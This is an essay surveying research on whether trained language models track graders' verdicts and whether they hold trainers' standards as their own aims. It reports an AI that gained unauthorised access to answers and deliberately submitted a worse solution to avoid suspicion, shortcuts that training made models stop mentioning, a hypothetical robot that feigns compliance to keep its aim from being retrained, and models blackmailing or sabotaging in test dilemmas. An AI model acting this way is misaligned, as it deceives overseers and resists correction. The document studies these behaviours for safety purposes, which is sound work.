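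Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is hard to explain unless the model represented both the right answers and how somebody would judge its work, since with only one of these representations it would have had no reason to make its solution worse.

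Developers can't rely on written reasoning to reveal every such case, because training can change that reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google estimated the effect of training on written reasoning by analysing a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that usually indicate shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

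In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is fairly good evidence that training on the reasoning made the model in the original run stop mentioning them. It doesn't show whether that model kept an internal state that marks shortcuts and only stopped writing about them, or lost that state too.

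### Looking for the verdict inside a model

Researchers can look past a model's written reasoning by fitting a probe to its activations, as they did with AlphaZero. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) used probes to find out what models had learned from feedback. They expected a model that had learned its feedback accurately to have similar activations for outputs that would have received similar feedback. They trained probes to estimate the feedback from a trained model's activations and compared these estimates with the true feedback. They also checked whether the features that the probes associated with positive feedback matched those that GPT-4 described as related to it.

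If the estimates closely matched the true feedback, that would show that a model's activations carry information about the verdict. But the activations could carry that information without any state that represents the verdict. The coin sorter's weight and stamp readings, for example, predict the operator's rewards very well on their own.

A state that represents the verdict should depend on who is judging, and it should change if the model is told that the operator can now recognise the forgery. Marks and colleagues compared activations with one feedback signal, so their method provides evidence about whether a model has learned what the feedback favoured. It wasn't designed to test whether the model also represents the facts, or whether its answers depend on the states that the probes measure.

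Another approach is to give a model a known aim and test whether anyone can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to please a flawed reward model and looked for that aim inside it. According to Højmark and colleagues, the researchers used synthetic documents to teach the model what reward models prefer, and the model generalised to behave accordingly. So this model had information about a verdict and followed it. Because the researchers put that information there deliberately, the experiment tests methods for detecting such an aim. It shows that a model can acquire one, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training on feedback produces it.

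The best evidence from ordinary training comes from Anthropic's reports on two of its Claude models, which Højmark and colleagues summarise. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, probes found different internal representations for environments that were easier and harder to exploit. This difference grew over training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders.

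Anthropic's researchers also steered Claude Fable 5's activity away from the representation of the grader. Its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, so it must have been using that representation or something closely tied to it. A fall in reward alone would be weaker evidence, because disturbing a network's activity can make it worse at a task for many reasons.

These findings go further than a probe that predicts feedback, because they concern the grader itself and include a test of whether the model uses its representation of the grader. But they don't establish that the model follows a grader's mistakes even when its own information about the facts contradicts them. A student can think about the examiner and still give answers she believes. To show that a model represents both the fact and the verdict and follows the verdict, researchers also need to find out what it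 believes about the particular case.

### Belief and assertion

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech without regard for the truth, whereas a liar keeps track of the truth in order to avoid saying it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) applies this idea to language models with a Bullshit Index, which measures a model's indifference to truth by comparing its internal belief with what it asserts.

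Suppose the coin operator could find out what her model believes about each coin. An honest model would call a coin legal tender if and only if it believed the coin was. A consistent liar would do the reverse, so its assertions would depend on its beliefs just as strongly. An indifferent model might call 90% of coins legal tender whatever it believed, perhaps because customers like to hear it. An honest but badly informed model would tell customers many falsehoods, but it wouldn't be indifferent, because its assertions would still follow its beliefs.

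The researchers tested models on three collections of cases. The largest described in the abstract, BullshitEval, contains 2,400 scenarios for 100 different AI assistants. They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made bullshit significantly worse. Prompting models to reason step by step increased some forms of it, notably empty rhetoric and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. If the customer asked whether his round pound was legal tender, a model that answered only that the coin had been legal tender for many years would be paltering, though a rater who checked each sentence for accuracy would find no mistake.

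Of the studies of feedback training, this one comes closest to showing that a model can have information about the facts while its assertions depend on something else. Unlike the 2024 study of misleading answers, it compares the model's assertions with the model's own beliefs. But a model that is indifferent to truth isn't necessarily attending to its raters' verdict. It might assert what it expects raters to approve, or it might have picked up sales phrases that raters rewarded. Researchers could separate these possibilities by changing what the model believes about its raters, as Højmark and colleagues did with graders.

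The comparison also depends on measuring belief correctly. When researchers ask a model what it believes, its answer is another assertion that feedback may have shaped. A probe fitted to examples that people have labelled true or false may find a state that tracks what people consider true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like, and argue that each has limitations as a test on its own.

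Accuracy requires the state to usually match the truth on subjects where the model is well informed. A state that tracks people's verdicts will also meet this requirement wherever people are usually right.

Coherence concerns how the states for different statements fit together. If a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the statement that the round pound is legal tender, it should assign 0.2 to the statement that it isn't. Approval rates for opposing answers don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose 70% of raters would approve an answer that the coin is legal tender, and 45% would approve a well-argued answer that it isn't. A state that matched these figures would be incoherent as a belief about the coin, because they add up to 115%, but it could be an accurate estimate of approval. Researchers can therefore use coherence to separate fact from verdict without knowing the fact, but only where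 raters are inconsistent.

Uniformity requires the same kind of state to work across subjects. A probe that detects true statements about coins but not about rivers is probably detecting something specific to coins. Raters' mistakes often vary by subject, so a state that tracks their verdicts may fail this test. But it could pass if the model has a general representation of what people will approve.

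Use is the condition that researchers can't test with probes unless they also intervene on the model's internal state. After training on approval, an accurate, coherent and uniform state might stop controlling what the model tells customers but still control its other behaviour. For example, a model that also operates the till might tell a customer that his round pound is legal tender but refuse to accept it. If researchers then change the state so that it marks the round pound as legal tender, and the model starts accepting the coin, that is good evidence that the model was using a representation of the coin's status all along, despite what it told the customer.

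## When does a trained agent hold a standard as its own aim?

A language model that operates a till might refuse an old round pound coin because the coin is no longer legal tender, because its trainers reward refusals, or because accepting the coin would lead them to retrain the model. In each case the model can represent the coin's status correctly and act on it, so knowing what its internal states represent doesn't tell us whether taking only legal tender is one of its aims. There is also reason to doubt that any trained model could have such an aim of its own, because somebody else decided what would count as success before it learned anything.

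### A reward function that learning can't revise

Sripada (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, argues that no agent built on reinforcement learning can be truly morally responsible for what it does. The conclusion is about praise and blame, but most of the steps concern aims:

1. A designer or biology fixes the agent's reward function in advance, and this function sets what the agent seeks for its own sake.
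2. An agent acts knowingly if its estimates of future reward are accurate, and competently if it makes no mistakes. An agent that does both can choose only actions that serve its reward function.
3. Learning changes the agent's estimates and its policy but not its reward function, because learning needs that function as its criterion of success.
4. So an agent with a bad reward function can't knowingly and competently do good, and it can't learn to have better aims.
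5. Intuitively, then, it isn't morally responsible for the bad things it does.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for cheese and nothing for grapes. It may reach the grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know where the cheese is. But if it knows where both are and makes no mistakes, it will always go for the cheese.

Sripada allows that people aren't born wanting everything they come to want. A fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team, may have started with a liking for his father's company and for displays of athleticism, and become attached to the team through them. On this view, biology fixes the basis for such attachments but not their objects. Similarly, a child may start with a need for affection and become attached to keeping promises because her parents are warm when she keeps them.

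Sripada considers several ways for the agent to escape its fixed reward function. Putting it in a much larger world would not help, because a fixed reward function constrains a choice among millions of actions as much as a choice between two. Adding randomness would not help either, since a coin sorter that reversed one decision in ten would only be less predictable. Engineers could also let the agent learn its reward function, but this would require a higher-order standard for scoring the candidate functions, and that standard would itself be fixed.

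Moral reasoning looks more promising. An agent with the purely formal aim of doing whatever morality requires might start out believing that it may deceive others for its own benefit, ask whether it could rationally will that principle as a universal law, and then give the principle up. Sripada replies that a "devilish" agent, whose aim is to do whatever its selfish interests require, could follow the same reasoning to the same conclusion without being moved by it. This is a good objection to the view that reasoning alone would correct every agent. But the first agent still has a lot of freedom, because it can reject any particular principle its trainer taught it.

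The remaining way to avoid this conclusion is to argue that experience might bring different reward functions together, as evidence can bring different beliefs together. Suppose one person gives odds of 1 to 9 that a batch of coins contains forgeries, and another gives odds of 9 to 1. Each then sees ten independent pieces of evidence, all twice as likely if there are forgeries as if there are none. Both multiply their odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so the first becomes 99.1% confident and the second 99.99%.

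Sripada answers that degrees of belief correspond to an agent's policy and its estimates of reward, not to its reward function, because learning changes all three. The reward function corresponds to the standard by which one judges degrees of belief, such as the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between a belief and the truth. The evidence about the coins changes both people's beliefs but not that standard. The reply seems correct, because two agents with different policies may converge if they share a reward function, but there is no reason to expect them to converge if they don't.

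The argument also applies to people if they are reinforcement learning agents, a possibility Sripada takes seriously and treats as an open empirical question. A child who grows up to keep her promises would then be no more responsible for keeping them than a trained model would be.

The argument also doesn't show that the aims belong to the trainer. Sripada calls the reward function the agent's "North Star", and an agent can have an aim it had no say in. So the argument gives more reason to doubt that an agent controls its ultimate aims than that it has them, and even the doubt about control depends on whether the reward function gives the agent its aims.

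### Does the agent pursue its reward?

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a trained agent usually doesn't adopt the standard used to reward it as its own aim. On Turner's view, reward "chisels" patterns of thought and behaviour into the agent rather than becoming the target it optimises for. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* repeats one of Turner's examples, a pattern that makes a robot grab rubbish when it sees some near the centre of its view. If a trainer rewards the robot for this, the update strengthens the computations that led to the grab. Those computations were about rubbish, and the update doesn't add any thought about reward.

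This denies Sripada's first premise, that the reward function sets what the agent seeks for its own sake. The second premise then fails too, because an agent could know which action would earn the most reward, make no mistakes, and still choose another. The third premise, that learning doesn't revise the reward function, can still be true, but the function would be part of the agent's training and not necessarily its aim.

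The CoinRun agent is some evidence for Turner's view, since it ran past the coin, the only thing that had ever earned it a reward. But it didn't understand what earned reward, so it didn't knowingly turn any down. A capable model that understood its own training and passed up an easy reward to do the task properly would be much better evidence.

Other researchers also question the link between reward and aims. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals amount to maximising reward, as one of the field's dogmas. *Reward Function Design* points out that actor-critic systems generally judge complex plans by the critic's learned estimates rather than the reward function. Training pulls those estimates towards the true rewards, but they diverge from them in unfamiliar situations. An agent could therefore plan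 carefully towards something its trainer never rewarded.

*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes that for natural agents such as people, reward is evidence about what is valuable. A signal from the retina helps the brain work out how far away an object is, but the resulting representation is about distance, not about the retina. An agent would similarly use reward signals to learn about "basic value", the quantity it is really trying to obtain. Such an agent can discount a reward, as someone might want a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories. The agent also has no reason to press a button that produces reward signals, because that would only give it misleading evidence.

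If the coin sorter were such an agent, it could regard the operator's approval of a forgery as a mistake. But de Font-Reaulx holds that basic value never changes, and that learning can fail when the signals are systematically misleading, as when sugar tastes good to someone who would be better off eating healthily. Sripada could therefore restate the argument with basic value in place of reward. Under this proposal, an agent could overrule its trainer's verdicts but could not choose its ultimate target.

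### Critics of Turner's claim

Turner's argument was mainly about policy-gradient methods that don't give the agent a model of its environment. One contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of the claim, argues that it fails even for these methods, because they can produce a network that pursues reward.

The contributor's example is a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever. If engineers stop training it and move the reward to the right lever, it keeps pulling left. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one choice to the next, can receive its past rewards as input. After training in which the reward moves many times, it stops pulling the left lever after a few pulls without reward, even though its parameters no longer change.

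A little arithmetic shows why a few failures are enough. Suppose the better lever pays 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, and that there is a 1% chance that the levers have just changed places. A failure is four times as likely if they have. After k failures in a row, the odds that a swap has happened are

(0.01/0.99) × 4ᵏ

This is about 0.65 after three failures and 2.6 after four, so the network should switch after the fourth. By contrast, the simple coin sorter needed hundreds of coins to learn to refuse round pounds. A recurrent sorter trained under an operator who kept changing her mind might need only a few.

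So the kind of training matters less than Turner's critics and supporters sometimes suggest, and what the network can observe and remember matters more. It is still unclear whether the recurrent network pursues reward itself or only the lever that produces it, because reward is its only evidence about the levers. One could test this by letting the network set its own reward reading to 1 without pulling either lever.

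Some systems select for predicted reward by design. If a language model writes several answers and a program submits the one a reward model scores highest, the whole system optimises that score, whatever the language model itself has learned to pursue. Another contributor thinks that intelligent planners in general will optimise for reward, but admits that people often don't seem to. They die for those they love, and they say they would refuse the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would simulate a life of the best possible experiences.

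Language models pose a further problem for Turner because they learn about reward and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so they already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner has since accepted this but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that pursues the reward signal for its own sake. Cheating on a programming test doesn't refute that prediction, since a model can look for an unintended way to pass without caring about the reward that follows. The late o3 checkpoints, which gave more weight to what they believed their grader preferred, are stronger evidence against it, although they could have wanted the grader's approval as a means to something else.

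Whether a trained agent pursues reward therefore seems to be an empirical question whose answer varies from system to system. Sripada's first premise may be true of some agents, but it doesn't follow from their having been trained by reward.

### Three relations to a trainer's objective

An agent that does what its trainer rewards may have any of several aims. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. After long and varied training, it does very well by the objective that training rewards. They describe three ways this could come about:

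- The agent has internalised the objective. Training has adjusted its own aim until the two match.
- The agent is corrigible. It has a model of the objective, and its aim is to pursue whatever that model contains.
- The agent is deceptive. It has a model of the objective but wants something else, and it complies so that training won't change what it wants.

Three cashiers might all refuse old round pound coins, which are no longer legal tender. The first thinks a shop should take only legal tender. The second wants to do whatever the manager wants, which for now is to take only legal tender. The third wants to keep his job until he has saved enough to leave. Only the first holds the rule as an aim in itself, though the second sincerely follows it.

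The objective here is the one that training actually rewards. A coin sorter that fully internalised it would accept the forgery that the operator always passes, so it would not have her standard as its aim. Hubinger and colleagues likewise note that an agent can be corrigible towards the training objective without being corrigible towards its programmers' intentions.

Their example of deception is a robot on a small grid. Training rewards it for going to corner A, but its own aim is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five runs, and its programmers can change it only after the first or second run. If it goes to B on the first run, they will change its aim to reaching A, and it will visit B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its own aim and can visit B on the last three, so a robot that knows all this does best by pretending to aim for A.

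Such deception requires the agent to care about what happens after the next update to its parameters. The agent must also know that training selects it for some objective, and expect the threat of modification to end. A robot that cared only about the current run would go straight to B, and training would correct it.

Hubinger and colleagues thought there were more ways for training to produce a deceptive agent than a sincerely compliant one. An agent that knows the training objective and complies with it to serve a different aim still scores well, so training puts little pressure on that aim to change. A corrigible agent aims at whatever its model of the objective describes, so it needs that model first, but an agent that has such a model may already have begun to deceive.

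These arguments are about what training might do, and there are also considerations against them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions that reinforcement learning may favour motives that need less reasoning, and simply seeking reward takes less reasoning than working out that compliance serves a distant end. Ends that never affect behaviour in training might also fade. A person who first kept promises to be liked may eventually keep them without thinking about being liked, and something similar could happen in a network.

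The same post explains why the aims a developer intends may be at a disadvantage. If the rewards contain mistakes, an agent that sincerely follows the developer's standard can earn less reward than one that pursues reward itself, just as a sorter that tracks legal tender can earn less than one that tracks the operator's verdicts. The agent may still learn the intended aim, because training rarely finds the best possible policy and a language model may already understand that aim well. Training could also produce several narrow motives, such as one for programming tests and another for conversation, and then it would be a mistake to look for a single aim.

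### Evidence that could separate the aims

Since all these agents comply in training, one has to look at situations in which they would behave differently. Suppose the operator has trained a capable agent to take only legal tender, and it now refuses round pounds. Two changes would be informative:

| Change | Agent that has internalised the rule | Agent that wants what the operator wants | Agent that complies for other ends |
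|---|---|---|---|
| The operator decides that she wants round pounds accepted, but the law stays the same | has a reason to go on refusing | accepts them | accepts them while she might retrain it |
| The agent comes to believe that nobody will ever check or retrain it | refuses them | refuses them | does whatever serves those ends |

Neither change is enough by itself to show whether the agent is corrigible, is deceptive or has internalised the rule. If the agent starts accepting round pounds when the operator changes her mind, it may be corrigible or deceptive. If it still refuses them when nobody can retrain it, it may be corrigible or may have internalised the rule.

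Developers can also credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts that a model which seeks reward will accept the offer, even if it knows that its developers will then try to remove this tendency. A model should refuse if it cares about keeping its influence after training, or if it simply doesn't want to do harm, so a refusal is less informative than an acceptance.

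The difficulty in every case is changing what the model believes. A capable model may suspect that an announcement is a test, and a model that is only pretending to hold the standard will then be especially careful. Training on synthetic documents, which researchers have used to change models' beliefs about graders, might help. Researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that its developers will never retrain it and another to believe that they retrain it every week. If the two copies behaved differently, that would suggest that at least some of the model's compliance serves other ends.

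*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model, which is used to predict an AI's motives, leaves out the effects of reflection and deliberation. This omission is serious here because many philosophers think reflection is what makes an aim a person's own.

### What would make the aim the agent's own?

A girl whose parents praise her for keeping promises and scold her for breaking them may grow up to keep her promises even when it is inconvenient. Most people would say the standard is now her own, although her parents chose it and taught it with rewards. Theories that explain why it is hers disagree about what else must be true of her.

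Harry Frankfurt held that whether an aim is a person's own depends on the present structure of their will. He compared two drug addicts who both crave the drug. One hates his craving and wishes it didn't move him to act, while the other is content that it does. Only the contented addict identifies with his craving. On this account, the woman's aim is her own if she wants her concern for promises to move her, however she came by it.

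The coin sorter fails this test, since it has no attitude towards its own tendencies. A language model can write that it endorses its values, but training could have produced that sentence without producing the endorsement. It would be better evidence if a model, without being asked to check, noticed that it was giving way to an insistent customer, judged this to be wrong by its own standard, and then gave a different answer.

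In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung includes a similar ability in a broader account. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons of its own if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then revise or endorse them. These conditions are meant to be sufficient, and Dung leaves open whether simpler systems could own their reasons in another way. This seems possible, since a young child may care about keeping a promise to a friend before she can think about her reasons for keeping it.

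Alfred Mele objects that an agent's present psychological structure isn't enough to make its values its own. In one of his cases, Ann is a hard-working philosopher who has developed her values over many years, and Beth is a more relaxed colleague. Brainwashers give Beth values just like Ann's, and she can't get rid of them. Beth now identifies with her work as fully as Ann does, but Mele denies that the new values are her own, because the brainwashers bypassed her capacity to control her mental life.

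David Zimmerman also thought that personal history matters. Michael McKenna at first defended structural accounts against examples like Beth's, but later proposed a modest historical condition. On such a view, an agent doesn't need a particular kind of past, but it must not have the wrong kind. A chance duplicate of the promise-keeping woman, like Swampman, would have no history of brainwashing, so her aims could be her own from the start.

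The woman passes the historical test if she was free to question her parents' rule as she grew up. She may have learned, for example, that she shouldn't keep a promise that would do serious harm. Her parents began to shape her before she could assess anything, but they didn't bypass her judgement, because she had none yet.

This test is harder to apply to a language model. At the start of pretraining there is nothing that could object, so early training resembles infancy more than brainwashing. Later, the model may be able to assess reasons quite well, but each update still changes its parameters whether or not it agrees. The historical view therefore raises more doubts about late training than early training. Much may depend on whether training works through the model's own assessment of reasons, as a parent's explanation works through a child's, or only makes certain answers more likely.

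Dung treats learning as a mark of autonomy for a related reason. A system that relies on what its designers built in remains largely under their control, whereas one that learns can develop goals they didn't intend, as the CoinRun agent did. But autonomy in this sense can't require an agent to disappoint its trainer. The woman's parents got the result they wanted, and she is still autonomous because she could have turned out differently.

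John Haugeland complained that computers don't "give a damn", meaning that nothing they do matters to them. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde gave one explanation of what it takes for something to matter. They defined an agent as a system that sets itself apart from its surroundings and regulates its exchanges with them by norms that come from its need to keep itself going. Bacteria meet this condition, since they die if they fail to find food. A trained model doesn't obviously meet it, because engineers maintain its hardware whether its answers are good or bad.

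A model doesn't gain a stake in a standard merely because a company may retire it for bad answers. The robot that pretends to want corner A deceives its programmers because the survival of its aim is at stake. If engineers made a model's continued existence depend on its verdicts about coins, the model might have an excellent reason to comply without any concern for legal tender. Survival also isn't what makes promise-keeping the woman's own aim, since she will sometimes keep a promise to her own disadvantage.

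Haugeland's later work suggests a better criterion: commitment to a standard. Someone committed to keeping promises tries to put things right when she realises she has forgotten one, even if the other person has forgotten it too, so she isn't just avoiding the consequences of breaking it. One could look for the same commitment in a model at a till, which might report that it had accepted a round pound by mistake even though no one would have found the error. But a model might also have learned that trainers reward confessions, so this test works only if the model believes that nobody is scoring it.

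All of these accounts allow a trainer's standard to become the agent's own. They require reflection, a history in which the agent's judgement was respected, or commitment, and an agent could in principle have all of these even if someone else taught it the standard. The coin sorter has none of them. For current language models, the evidence is strongest for reflection, which they can at least carry out in words, and weakest on whether anything matters to them.

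### How developers describe what they want

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models describes the character and values the company wants them to have and explains the reasons for its rules. Anthropic hopes that Claude will endorse these values on reflection as its own, which is close to Frankfurt's condition. The company also grants that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement, so the endorsement isn't strong evidence that the values are right. Mele's objection about Beth starts from the same worry.

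In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to internalise values and also to give high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI, partly in case training has given Claude bad values without anyone noticing. In the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, this means internalising a standard while remaining open to correction.

OpenAI places more weight on other people's aims. Its Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions run out, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets the boundaries,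 developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

This resembles the cashier who wants what the manager wants. But the other four values in the Spec are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, and a model can't honour these just by doing what the current user asks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the change of emphasis may be smaller than the reorganisation suggests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that the Spec now calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant", but this change in how OpenAI describes the model isn't evidence of what the model wants.

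凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Reuters, reports that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, and that OpenAI is exploring training methods to help them internalise its principles.

### Training on reasons

A trainer who only rewards or demonstrates the right decision leaves the learner to infer the reason for it. Li, Wichers and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) tested supplying the reason first. After pretraining, the researchers trained models on synthetic documents that discussed a specification of how the model should behave, and then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. They found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

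Suppose two models learn from the same thousand examples of a shop refusing round pounds. One has also read that a shop should respect the law, and the other that it should avoid coins its bank won't take. If a bank later refused a coin that was still legal tender, neither model could work out what to do from the refusals alone, but each could from the explanation it had read. Explanations can therefore help determine which standard a model learns when the verdicts fit more than one.

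In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training on good decisions alone with training on good decisions accompanied by good reasons. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resisted similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the training data also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data.

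A different dataset did as well with far less text. In it, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice that fitted Claude's constitution. Training on 3 million tokens of such advice reduced the rate to about 1%, although the model had never practised resisting temptation itself. The model also behaved better on a broader automated assessment than models trained on dilemmas like those in the test. One would expect this generalisation if the model had learned principles and not just a list of things to avoid.

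The quality of the reasons seems to have been crucial. The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely, and without this step the rate was 19%, hardly better than before training. The unrevised answers were advice about the same dilemmas, so having a model explain itself isn't enough. But rewriting could have improved both the reasons and the decisions, so it is difficult to say how much of the benefit came from each.

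Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate written answers rather than training it by reward. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts with suitable rewards. They also found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems persisted through later reinforcement learning. In one experiment, training on a large set of such texts reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

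Another of their results suggests that a model can attach a standard to a character. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave in stories. If a person kept promises only when people called her by her own name, it would be natural to say that she was playing a part, or that her commitment was still fragile.

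Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model might memorise the constitution without internalising it. Even good behaviour in new situations wouldn't show that the model had internalised it, because a corrigible model could use the constitution's reasons to work out what Anthropic wants, and a deceptive one could use them to pretend more convincingly. Some of their training documents described what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, and others described Claude's own preferences. They compared how well models learned the content from documents and from conversations. A further experiment could train one model on each kind of document, then teach both that Anthropic had changed its mind. If only the model trained on Claude's preferences kept to the old standard, that would be evidence that it held the standard as its own aim, though that model would also be harder for Anthropic to correct.
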